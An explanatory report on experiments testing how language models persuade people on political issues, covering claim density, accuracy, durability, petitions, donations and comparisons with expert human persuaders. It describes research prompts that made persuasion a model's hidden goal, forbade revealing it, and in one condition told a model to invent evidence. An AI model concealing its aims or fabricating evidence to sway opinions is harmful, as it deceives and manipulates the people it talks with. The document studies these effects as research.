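# What makes language-model political arguments persuasive, and the tradeoff with accuracy

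## Background: how AI persuasion is tested

AI political persuasion is the use of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to change people's opinions on political questions. Researchers study it mostly through randomized experiments, in which people chat with a model by text and report their views before and after. Much of this research is about which features of a model's arguments change minds and whether those arguments are true.

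*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported three such experiments with 19 models. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to argue with many facts, increased its persuasiveness more than using a larger model or giving it personal data about the listener did. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

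### Models, prompts and training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. No step in this process checks whether a statement is true. The model can produce an invented statistic as fluently as a real one, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately from persuasiveness.

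A prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes. In a chatbot, it usually combines the user's messages with hidden instructions from whoever runs the service. Changing the prompt costs almost nothing, takes effect at once and doesn't change the model's weights. In the *Science* experiments, the hidden instructions named a policy stance, made persuasion the model's primary goal and forbade it to reveal that goal. If the person already agreed, the model had to push for stronger agreement. The researchers then added a persuasion strategy. One such strategy, the information prompt, told the model to lead with evidence, data and research findings that the user probably hadn't seen before.

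Training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task. Post-training is any later training that shapes the model's behavior, and it needs far less computing power. Companies use it to turn a base model into a helpful assistant, and the same techniques can turn one into an advocate.

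Persuasion research often uses two of those techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate chosen examples, such as conversations that changed someone's mind. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people or from a reward model, a second model that rates candidate replies. In this research, it rates them by how far it predicts they will move the listener's opinion. A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. In the *Science* experiments, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model rated highest. Hackenburg and colleagues count this selection step as persuasion post-training, their term for any post-training meant specifically to make a model more persuasive, even though it doesn't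 change the persuading model's weights.

### Measuring a change of opinion

One stance in the *Science* experiments is that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more. A participant first answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: how far they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers subtract the "bad idea" answer from 100, so that 100 always means full agreement with the stance, and then average the three numbers. Someone who answers 40, 70 and 50 scores (40 + 30 + 50) / 3 = 40.

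A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment or control group. The treatment group talks with a model that argues for the stance, while the control group talks with a model about something harmless, such as dogs, paper books or working from home. Afterwards everyone answers the same three questions again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final score minus the control group's, in percentage points.

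In a hypothetical experiment, the treatment and control groups each have 1,000 people and start from an average of 48. After the conversations, the treatment group averages 59 and the control group 50, so the persuasive effect is 59 − 50 = 9 points. The treatment group rose by 11, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because the first round of questions had set people thinking. Without a control group, those 2 points would be counted as persuasion. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because chance alone decides who joins which group, so the groups should be similar in age, party and everything else apart from the conversation.

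The opening score doesn't appear in that subtraction, but it still earns its place. Analysts usually fit an equation of this form:

final score = a + b × opening score + τ × treatment + error

Here "treatment" is 1 for people who heard the argument and 0 for the rest, and τ is the estimated effect. If the treatment group had started one point higher, at 49, and b were 0.9, the estimate would fall from 9 to 8.1. The bigger benefit of adjusting for opening scores is precision, because opinions on net zero vary widely and most of that variation existed before the experiment. If the scores have a standard deviation of 28 and the opening and final scores correlate at 0.9, comparing final scores alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, while adjusting for opening scores reduces it to about 1.1. Since a good prompt and a mediocre one may differ by only a point or two, an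 experiment without that adjustment could easily miss the difference.

An effect of 9 points is an average, and it doesn't mean 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or a fifth of them by 45 while the rest didn't move.

The same logic extends to comparisons between models, prompts and training methods. If participants are randomly assigned to configurations, a difference in average final opinion between two configurations is a causal effect of switching from one to the other. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assign. They can assign an instruction to use many facts, but they don't directly set how many facts the model produces, so conclusions about the effect of the number of claims need further argument.

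### What researchers expected

Before these experiments, there was good reason to expect political arguments from language models to have little effect. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomized experiments on political advertising and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. But advertisements can't respond to what a viewer says, so it was still unclear how persuasive a conversation could be.

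According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people accept or reject evidence partly by whether it suits their political group. If so, facts are a particularly weak tool for persuasion, and appeals to identity, values or feeling work better. Other political scientists disputed this view well before language models arrived. As Hackenburg and colleagues recount, they had found that new information shifts people's views toward the position it supports, largely regardless of what they believed at the start.

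Two worries about AI itself were prominent. The first was personal targeting. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had become notorious for claims that it "microtargeted" voters in the 2016 EU referendum and US presidential election, and a language model could in principle write a different argument for every voter. The second was model size. *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, a University of Oxford news release on the *Science* paper, describes a common fear that models will grow steadily more persuasive as computing resources grow, which would concentrate influence among a few powerful actors. Researchers can test the first worry by giving personal data to some models and withholding it from others, and the second by comparing small models with large ones.

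### The 2025 study: 19 models and 707 issues

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is the lead author of two studies cited throughout this report, which are identified by year. The 2025 study, published in *Science*, included three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. Some people took part in more than one experiment, so the total of 76,977 represents 42,357 distinct people, all UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

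A conversation could last from 2 to 10 turns. Participants received their fixed fee after two, so nobody had to stay longer, yet the average conversation ran to 7 turns and 9 minutes. For each conversation the computer drew one of eight prompts:

- the information prompt;
- deep canvassing, which has the model draw out the person's views before arguing;
- storytelling;
- appeals to what other people think;
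- moral reframing, which ties the stance to the person's own values;
- parliamentary-style debate;
- a free mixture of all of these;
- a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

The experiments also randomized whether the model received personal information about the participant. In the first experiment, this was the participant's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. The later experiments added age, gender, education, party and several other items.

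The first experiment mainly tested the effect of model size. It compared 13 models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion and GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Companies post-train their models in different and secret ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size, so the researchers gave most of the open models the same generic chat training. Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation, and the team recontacted people a month later to see how much of the persuasion had lasted.

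The second experiment tested persuasion post-training. The researchers tested a small and a large Llama model, each in four versions: unmodified, with supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations from the first experiment, with the reward model, and with both. A separate group talked to a version instructed to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would persuade better than the truth. The third experiment tested the commercial models GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and two releases of GPT-4o. The researchers believe the two GPT-4o releases are the same size and differ only in post-training.

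The experiments covered 707 stances on British political issues. Ten came from YouGov polls and were used in the first conversation of the first experiment. The other 697 came partly from YouGov topics and partly from GPT-4o, and were checked manually. Hackenburg and colleagues call the set politically balanced, though they labeled 49.4% of the 697 stances as closer to Labour, 31.1% as closer to the Conservatives and the rest as neutral. An automated system extracted 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages and rated each for accuracy.

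The participants weren't a representative sample of the country, though weighting the main analyses to match the census by age, sex and education barely changed the results. A more serious limitation is that participants were paid. Few people outside a survey spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot meant to change their minds, and the experiments can't show how many would without being paid.

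### The 2026 study: models against people

The 2025 study compared models with one another but not with skilled humans. A 2023 meta-analysis had found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and an automated debating system from 2021 couldn't match professional debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with five classes of human persuader. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations in which a model or a human tried to persuade one of 6,923 people.

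| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | About 13 conversations in a qualifying tournament |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | About 16 paid hours and 25 practice conversations in all, plus coaching |
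| Professional canvassers | 19 on opinions, 18 on donations | £140 | 7 days' notice of the issues in the opinion experiment |

The selected laypeople were the top performers among 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy stances that everyone would argue for. Every class except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

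A website matched participants live with a person or a model without telling them which. As in 2025, participants rated a stance before and after the conversation on three 0–100 questions, and a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. To keep human persuaders from using AI-written text, the site disabled copying and pasting. It also prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people who would otherwise paste in prepared answers.

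The first experiment included laypeople and debaters. In the second, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, reread their old conversations with a score attached, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Another group of participants talked with an AI restricted to replies of about 51 words after a delay of about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own pace. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to bring the running average back to the target. For example, if replies averaged 60 words halfway through data collection, the next request would be for 42 words.

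The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and took part in the third and fourth experiments. The third used the same opinion questions as before. The fourth measured behaviour, using the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to the charity Save the Children after the conversation.

The models in the 2026 study included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all newer than any model in the 2025 study. In the three opinion experiments, all the models used the information prompt, the strategy that had done best in 2025. The 2026 study can therefore compare people with AI at its strongest known setting, but it can't show how that prompt compares with others. In September 2026, the team invited all participants back to answer the opinion questions or make the donation decision again.

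## What counts as being persuaded

In most AI persuasion experiments, a person counts as persuaded if they give a higher number on a 0–100 scale a few minutes after a conversation. In ordinary speech, being persuaded often also means that the new opinion lasts or that the person acts on it. A party campaigning months before an election needs opinions to last until the vote, while a fundraiser may need only one donation. Most of what researchers know about facts, training and accuracy in AI persuasion comes from opinions reported within minutes, so it matters how well those opinions predict lasting change and action.

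### Opinions months later

One month after the first experiment of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted its participants. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o and answered both times, 36% of the immediate persuasive effect remained for the first conversation and 42% for the second.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that persuasion faded more slowly in an American sample. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. On a five-point scale, its effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 after five weeks, so 57% remained. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supports the policy. The video's initial effect was nearly the same, and 56% of it remained, which suggests that lasting change isn't unique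 to AI or to conversation.

The follow-up to the 2026 study covered a much longer period. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the study's three opinion experiments rated their stances again. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

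At the follow-up, 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. The human figure is very uncertain, and the true share could be as high as a quarter, so Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that AI's effects didn't fade faster. They had some reason to expect faster fading, because AI's long, rapid replies may leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to be short-lived. The team hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but they used the same statistical models as in the preregistered analyses, and people who had talked with AI were as likely to return as people who had talked with humans.

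The three follow-ups used different models, issues and participants, so together they don't show how one effect fades over time. Very roughly, half of the effect is gone after a month and most of the rest within a year. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### Petitions and donations

Reporting an opinion takes little effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can also get people to act. Its petition study consisted of two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs, and a model tried to persuade them to sign it. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address,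 and agreeing to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

People who had talked with a persuading model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave the organization about 8p more of their bonus. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but that effect was not statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

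The petition study offers no evidence that the configurations that change the most opinions also collect the most signatures, so it doesn't support measuring opinions alone. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. But these correlations are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because each is based on few data points. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second.

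The results for the information prompt are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. Yet both increased signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information prompt was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures:

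| Strategy in the second petition experiment | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Free mixture of all the strategies | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Small commitments leading up to a pledge | 20.6 points |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 points |

Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Strategies that people said taught them more also changed more opinions (a correlation of 0.85), but didn't produce more signatures (−0.16).

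The 2026 study cites this work as showing that information-dense conversations are less effective at moving people to political action. That is true of the second experiment but not the first, where the information prompt did about as well as the alternatives. Even in the second, its effect was large, at 16.2 points. Facts about an issue do get people to sign, but they seem to lose their advantage over other approaches.

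One explanation is that the two outcomes depend on different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinion change was concentrated among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing was concentrated among those who did. Someone who already wants better treatment for mother pigs has little room to change their opinion, but may not have signed a petition yet. Political scientists call getting supporters to act mobilization and distinguish it from persuasion. A study that measures only opinions will mostly miss it.

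The 2026 study's donation experiment drew on these results. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to share concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, a strategy the petition study had tested separately from facts about the issue. It competed against the 18 canvassers, whose firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After talking for about ten minutes, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

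Compared with a control group, people who talked with the canvassers gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI's lead was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave something was 6 points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated 12.9p more. Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven psychological routes to giving that the researchers asked about, from emotion to making a concrete plan. As the researchers acknowledge, these uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so they are little help in identifying which part of the AI's approach worked.

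About four and a half months later, the team gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. By then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The AI group gave 1.4 points more than the canvasser group, with a confidence interval of −2.2 to 5.0. This is hardly a failure for a fundraiser, since the charity keeps the money from the first round, but it is more of a problem for a political campaign, because polling day may come months after the conversation. Neither study measured voting, and the actions they did measure required fairly little of participants.

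### Telling researchers what they want to hear

Participants sometimes guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. AI persuasion experiments look vulnerable to it because participants answer the same questions before and after a chatbot argues for one side. Comparing them with a control group does little to correct for this, since control participants chat about dogs and get no hint of which answer the researchers would like.

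Evidence from other kinds of survey experiment is fairly reassuring. In a test with more than 12,000 people, cited in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants the hypothesis didn't change the treatment effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, used official turnout records to identify participants who had falsely said they voted, a sign that they give flattering answers about themselves. The treatment changed their reported politics by nearly the same amount as everyone else's, which suggests that a wish to look good wasn't driving the answers.

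Hackenburg and colleagues answer the objection with their follow-up. Someone who humored the researchers in November has no obvious reason to do it again the next September, and would have to remember which side the chatbot took. This is a good reply for the part of the effect that lasted, but that part is only 1.9 of the 12.9 points. The other 11 could be real changes of opinion that faded or politeness that wore off, and the follow-up can't distinguish the two.

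Signatures and donations are stronger evidence of same-day effects, because participants who sign or donate just to please the researchers have to accept unwanted emails or spend money. Comparisons between chatbot configurations are also more reliable than the raw effects, because participants would presumably be about as eager to please a chatbot that cites statistics as one that tells stories, unless one makes its aim more obvious.

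### Conversations outside paid surveys

Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then may accept it. Survey experiments pay participants to receive the message, so they measure whether people accept it but not how many would have the conversation without being paid.

To see what it costs to get people to receive a message, the team ran ads on Meta's platforms in February 2025 inviting people to talk with a chatbot about in-state tuition. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot, fewer than 1 in 250 of the accounts reached. In March the team offered $1 for a conversation. The payment attracted people, but in 59% of the resulting conversations the user said nothing.

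Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that a chatbot persuades voters more cheaply than advertising does. The unpaid Meta campaign cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the model. They assume a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their survey, so each net persuaded person costs 3.68 / 0.05 = $74. Paying Meta users lowers this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific lowers it to $48. They estimate $100 for YouTube video ads.

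The comparison depends heavily on how much of a video's survey effect would remain in a real campaign. The team asked 12 experts to estimate this, and the median answer was 14%. For the calculation they used the lowest answer, 1%, but left the chatbot's survey effect undiminished. At 5 cents per view, an ad with 1% of a 5-point effect costs 0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded person. With the median answer, the same ad costs about $7, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. The chatbot's cost is probably underestimated, since the team found that people on Prolific were more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is someone who now supports a policy, which may not change how they vote.

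Scale is a further obstacle. The team estimates that talking to every active Prolific user in the United States would persuade about 5,500 people, and that showing the Meta ad to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000. Ben Tappin argues more generally, in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Someone trying to shift public opinion may therefore gain more from a larger audience than from a better argument. Tappin also co-authored the 2025, 2026 and petition studies.

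These obstacles may be shrinking. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described bots that imitate candidates and text with thousands of potential voters at once, although some people in the political texting business doubted that AI would improve an annoying medium. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that by late October 2026 a growing number of midterm campaigns were experimenting with such conversations, sometimes to change voters' minds. Hundreds of millions of people also talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a company that wanted its chatbot to persuade them wouldn't need to advertise to reach them.

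People can also be persuaded without a conversation. In the 2025 study, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with the model added another 2.9. Reading a short message takes far less effort than nine minutes of debate, so the message may lose less of its effect outside a survey.

Hackenburg and colleagues expect the ranking of prompts and training methods to carry over better than the size of their effects. They cite earlier work in which effects among paid online workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. But people in both kinds of sample had agreed to take a survey, so the correlation is weak evidence about readers who are barely paying attention. Inattention could change the ranking too. The AI's replies in the 2026 study's first two experiments averaged 294 words, so someone who reads only the first two lines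 of each will miss most of the facts.

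## How the number of factual claims affects persuasion

Language models tend to change more minds when they make more factual claims. Researchers use the term "claim density" for the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Despite its name, claim density is a total, so it doubles if a conversation goes on for twice as long at the same pace.

### Counting claims

A fact-checkable claim is any statement that someone could check against evidence. An invented message in favor of net zero might read:

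> I understand why you're worried about your bills. But wind farms now supply more than a quarter of Britain's electricity, and new ones cost less to run than gas plants. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and its economy has grown. Don't we owe our children the same?

This message makes four factual claims, about wind's share of electricity, its running costs, the date of Sweden's tax and the growth of Sweden's economy. The sympathetic opening and the closing question aren't counted. Each claim counts once, whether or not it is true or helps the argument. The claim about Sweden's growth counts even though the economy might have grown just as much without the tax. The count is partly a matter of judgment, since another reader might treat the sentence about Sweden as a single claim.

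In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in 668,823 messages, and it found about 0.7 per message. To check its counts, the team hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages. The average of their counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The two fact-checkers' counts had a correlation of 0.78 with each other, so GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

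This check is reassuring, but it probably makes the method look better than it is. The team chose messages spread evenly from 0 to 10 claims, and correlations tend to be higher in such a sample than among ordinary messages, which mostly contain few claims or none. All 198 messages also came from one release of GPT-4o. And a correlation can't show whether the counter consistently finds twice as many claims as a person would, an error that would halve any estimate of persuasion per claim.

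### Length, argument quality and learning

Research on conspiracy beliefs suggests that the apparent effect of claims is not really an effect of length, even though longer messages usually contain more claims. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue American adults out of conspiracy theories they believed, and randomly varied its instructions. One group talked with a version told to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive. Another talked with a version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, though it still said the theory was false.

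| Instructions to the model | Words | Claims | Claims per 100 words | Reduction in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 | Large |
| Keep replies short | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 | About as large |
| Use no facts | 829 | 7.1 | 0.9 | Much smaller |

The version without facts wrote more words than the short version but persuaded much less, so length alone can't explain the results. However, the version without facts also had to avoid reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of facts. Leaving out claims may also have made the short version less persuasive, because Costello and colleagues sized their groups to detect a halving of the effect and could easily have missed a smaller loss.

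Claim density doesn't measure argument quality. A message that lists ten loosely related statistics scores 10, while an argument that a policy is unfair may score 0 even if it is a good argument. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how strong their partner's arguments were, but this measures only how strong the arguments seemed to participants.

The 2025 study also measured how much people felt they had learned, by asking how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Hackenburg and colleagues used this as a second measure of information, in case GPT-4o and the fact-checkers were both finding more claims in certain styles of writing. Across prompts, it correlated with persuasion at 0.90 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.00). It usually rises with claim density, but the two can come apart, as they did among the four models in the third experiment when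 they used the information prompt:

| Model | Claims per conversation | "I learned a lot" (0–100) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 72 | 10.4 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 79 | 15.5 points |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 80 | 15.4 points |
| Grok 3 | 35.3 | 75 | 11.8 points |

Grok 3 made the most claims, and its claims were the least accurate, but people changed their minds less than with GPT-4.5 and felt they had learned less. Among these four models, persuasion was more closely related to how much people felt they had learned than to the number of claims. This doesn't show that feeling informed explains persuasion better, because being persuaded may itself make people report learning more, as with the ratings in the donation experiment.

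### Persuasion per claim

To estimate how persuasion varies with the number of claims, the team compared the eight prompts used in the 2025 study. They calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each prompt in each set of conversations, then fitted a line through these averages while allowing for differences between experiments. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

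The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. With only eight prompts to compare, the true relationship could be very weak or almost perfect. Some prompts fit the pattern badly. In the third experiment, the prompt to appeal to what other people think produced 12 claims per conversation, while the bare instruction to be persuasive produced 4 but was 0.9 points more persuasive. One possible reason is that "most voters support this" counts as a claim but gives the listener no reason to think the policy would work.

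Taken at face value, a slope of 0.30 means that going from 4 claims to 14 adds 3 points of persuasion. But the gain per claim varies a lot between experiments. In the second conversation of the first experiment, the information prompt produced 6.4 more claims than the bare instruction and 2.65 more points of persuasion, or 0.41 points per claim. In the third experiment, it produced 17.5 more claims but only 2.8 more points, or 0.16 per claim. The average slope of 0.30 would have predicted 5.2 points.

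The two experiments used different models, so their results aren't clean evidence of diminishing returns. But the gain per claim must eventually shrink. At 0.30 points per claim, 30 points of persuasion would take 100 claims, or about one every five seconds in a nine-minute conversation. Someone who starts at 85 on the scale can't rise by more than 15 points, however many claims they hear.

### How much of the difference claims explain

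The researchers randomized other factors besides prompts. Across all their configurations, 44% of the variation in persuasion was associated with differences in claim density. Among models post-trained by commercial developers, the figure was 75%. Both estimates come from a two-stage regression.

In the first stage, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted how many claims each configuration would produce. It used only the experiment, model, post-training, prompt and use of personal data. The prediction for each conversation came from a forest that hadn't been fitted to that conversation, so it couldn't rely on the conversation's actual claim count.

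In the second stage, the team used the predicted number of claims, along with each person's opening opinion and the experiment they were in, to predict their final opinion. They then compared three equations by their R², the share of the variation in final opinions that an equation accounts for. The baseline equation left out the predicted claims, and the second included them. The third, an upper limit, also included a forest's direct prediction of how far each configuration would change people's minds. The share explained by claims is then:

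(R² with claims − baseline R²) / (upper-limit R² − baseline R²)

For example, if the three values were 0.700 for the baseline, 0.711 with claims and 0.725 for the upper limit, the share would be 0.011 / 0.025 = 44%. The 44% is therefore a share of the differences between configurations, and claims explain far less of the variation between people.

### Whether the claims cause the persuasion

A curious participant may ask more questions, draw more claims out of the model and also be easier to persuade. That would create a correlation between the number of claims and persuasion even if the claims had no effect. The first stage removes the influence of such differences between participants, because the forest's predictions depend only on what the researchers assigned.

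The researchers randomized prompts but not claim density, and the information prompt also tells the model to cite studies and experts, use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case. If any of these persuades people, the regression's estimate for the number of claims will include its effect.

The reward model results suggest that factors other than the number of claims do matter. When a reward model chose the Llama models' replies in the second experiment, claim density rose by 1.15 and persuasion by 2.32 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, although Hackenburg and colleagues treat the rise in both measures as support for the role of information. The remaining gain must come from better claims or from something other than claims.

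A newer model also seems to have persuaded people with fairly few claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave GPT-5.6 the 2025 information prompt and counted its claims by the same procedure. Among people who saw no label or warning about the chatbot, GPT-5.6 made about 8 claims per conversation, compared with 22 for GPT-4.5 using the same prompt in 2025. Those people's support for the policies still rose by 12.6 points. GPT-5.6 made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the 2025 average of 0.70, but the 2025 average includes every prompt and many weak models, and the 2026 conversations ended after at most six turns.

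Every group in the experiment heard a persuasive argument, so the result isn't a persuasive effect in the usual sense. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in 2025. Even so, 8 claims seem to be enough for a large change of opinion.

### AI against expert humans

The 2026 study came closer to a direct test by comparing AI with people, who type much more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the three opinion experiments and found that AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader, beating random laypeople by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, winners of the qualifying tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters by 4.6. Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a person, depending on the class of persuader.

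When the team estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, even the best human, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. AI's lead held on all ten issues and was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, against 5.4 among the better informed). One would expect this difference if people were responding to new information, although knowledgeable people may differ in other ways too.

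The second experiment was designed to close the gap by coaching the human debaters and limiting the AI's responses to human length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Gap to unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | 6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | 4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | About 12 | 4.2 points |
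| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |

The gap of 6.0 points for uncoached debaters is larger than the pooled figure of 4.6 points because it uses only the first experiment. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that debaters made roughly 3 claims before coaching and 4.6 after.

Restricting the length and speed of the AI's messages cut the number of claims it made by two-thirds and eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6). People stayed for about as many turns with the restricted AI (6.4) as with the unrestricted one (6.5), so shorter conversations don't explain the loss.

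Coaching did much less. The debaters wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5 that includes zero. This is weak evidence against the importance of claims, because a debater who goes from 3 claims to 5 is still far below 37, and the experiment couldn't reliably detect the small gain that two more claims might bring.

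The participants' ratings are consistent with the idea that information makes the AI persuasive. Restricting the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people felt they had learned by about 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how understood people felt and how enjoyable the AI was to talk to fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points, while ratings of how human it seemed rose by 7.5.

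Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Using the logarithm means that each doubling in the number of claims counts equally. The fit was just as close among humans (89%) and among AI models (90%). But there were only 13 groups, and only four were human. With four points, a fit that close would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The groups also differed in ways other than the number of claims. World-class debaters know more than laypeople about how to make a case, and would probably persuade better with the same facts.

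When the researchers included the number of claims and the number of words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. They also tested whether AI was more persuasive because it sounded more certain, as earlier work had suggested. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for this left its persuasive advantage intact.

### What the speed test leaves open

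The restriction simultaneously changed the number of claims, the number of words and the wait for each reply, and any of these changes could have made the AI less persuasive. With 55 words, it had less room to explain why a fact mattered or to answer an objection. Someone who waited a minute and a half for every reply may have lost interest or used the time to think of counterarguments. The test is good evidence that AI's advantage depends on how much it can write and how fast, but the conclusion that the number of claims matters relies on the correlations and ratings.

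The number of claims doesn't explain one result in the same experiment. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, though the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters fewer than 5. An increase from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with 4.2 more points of persuasion, or 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the restricted AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points. The debaters evidently persuaded more with each claim, or with the rest of what they wrote.

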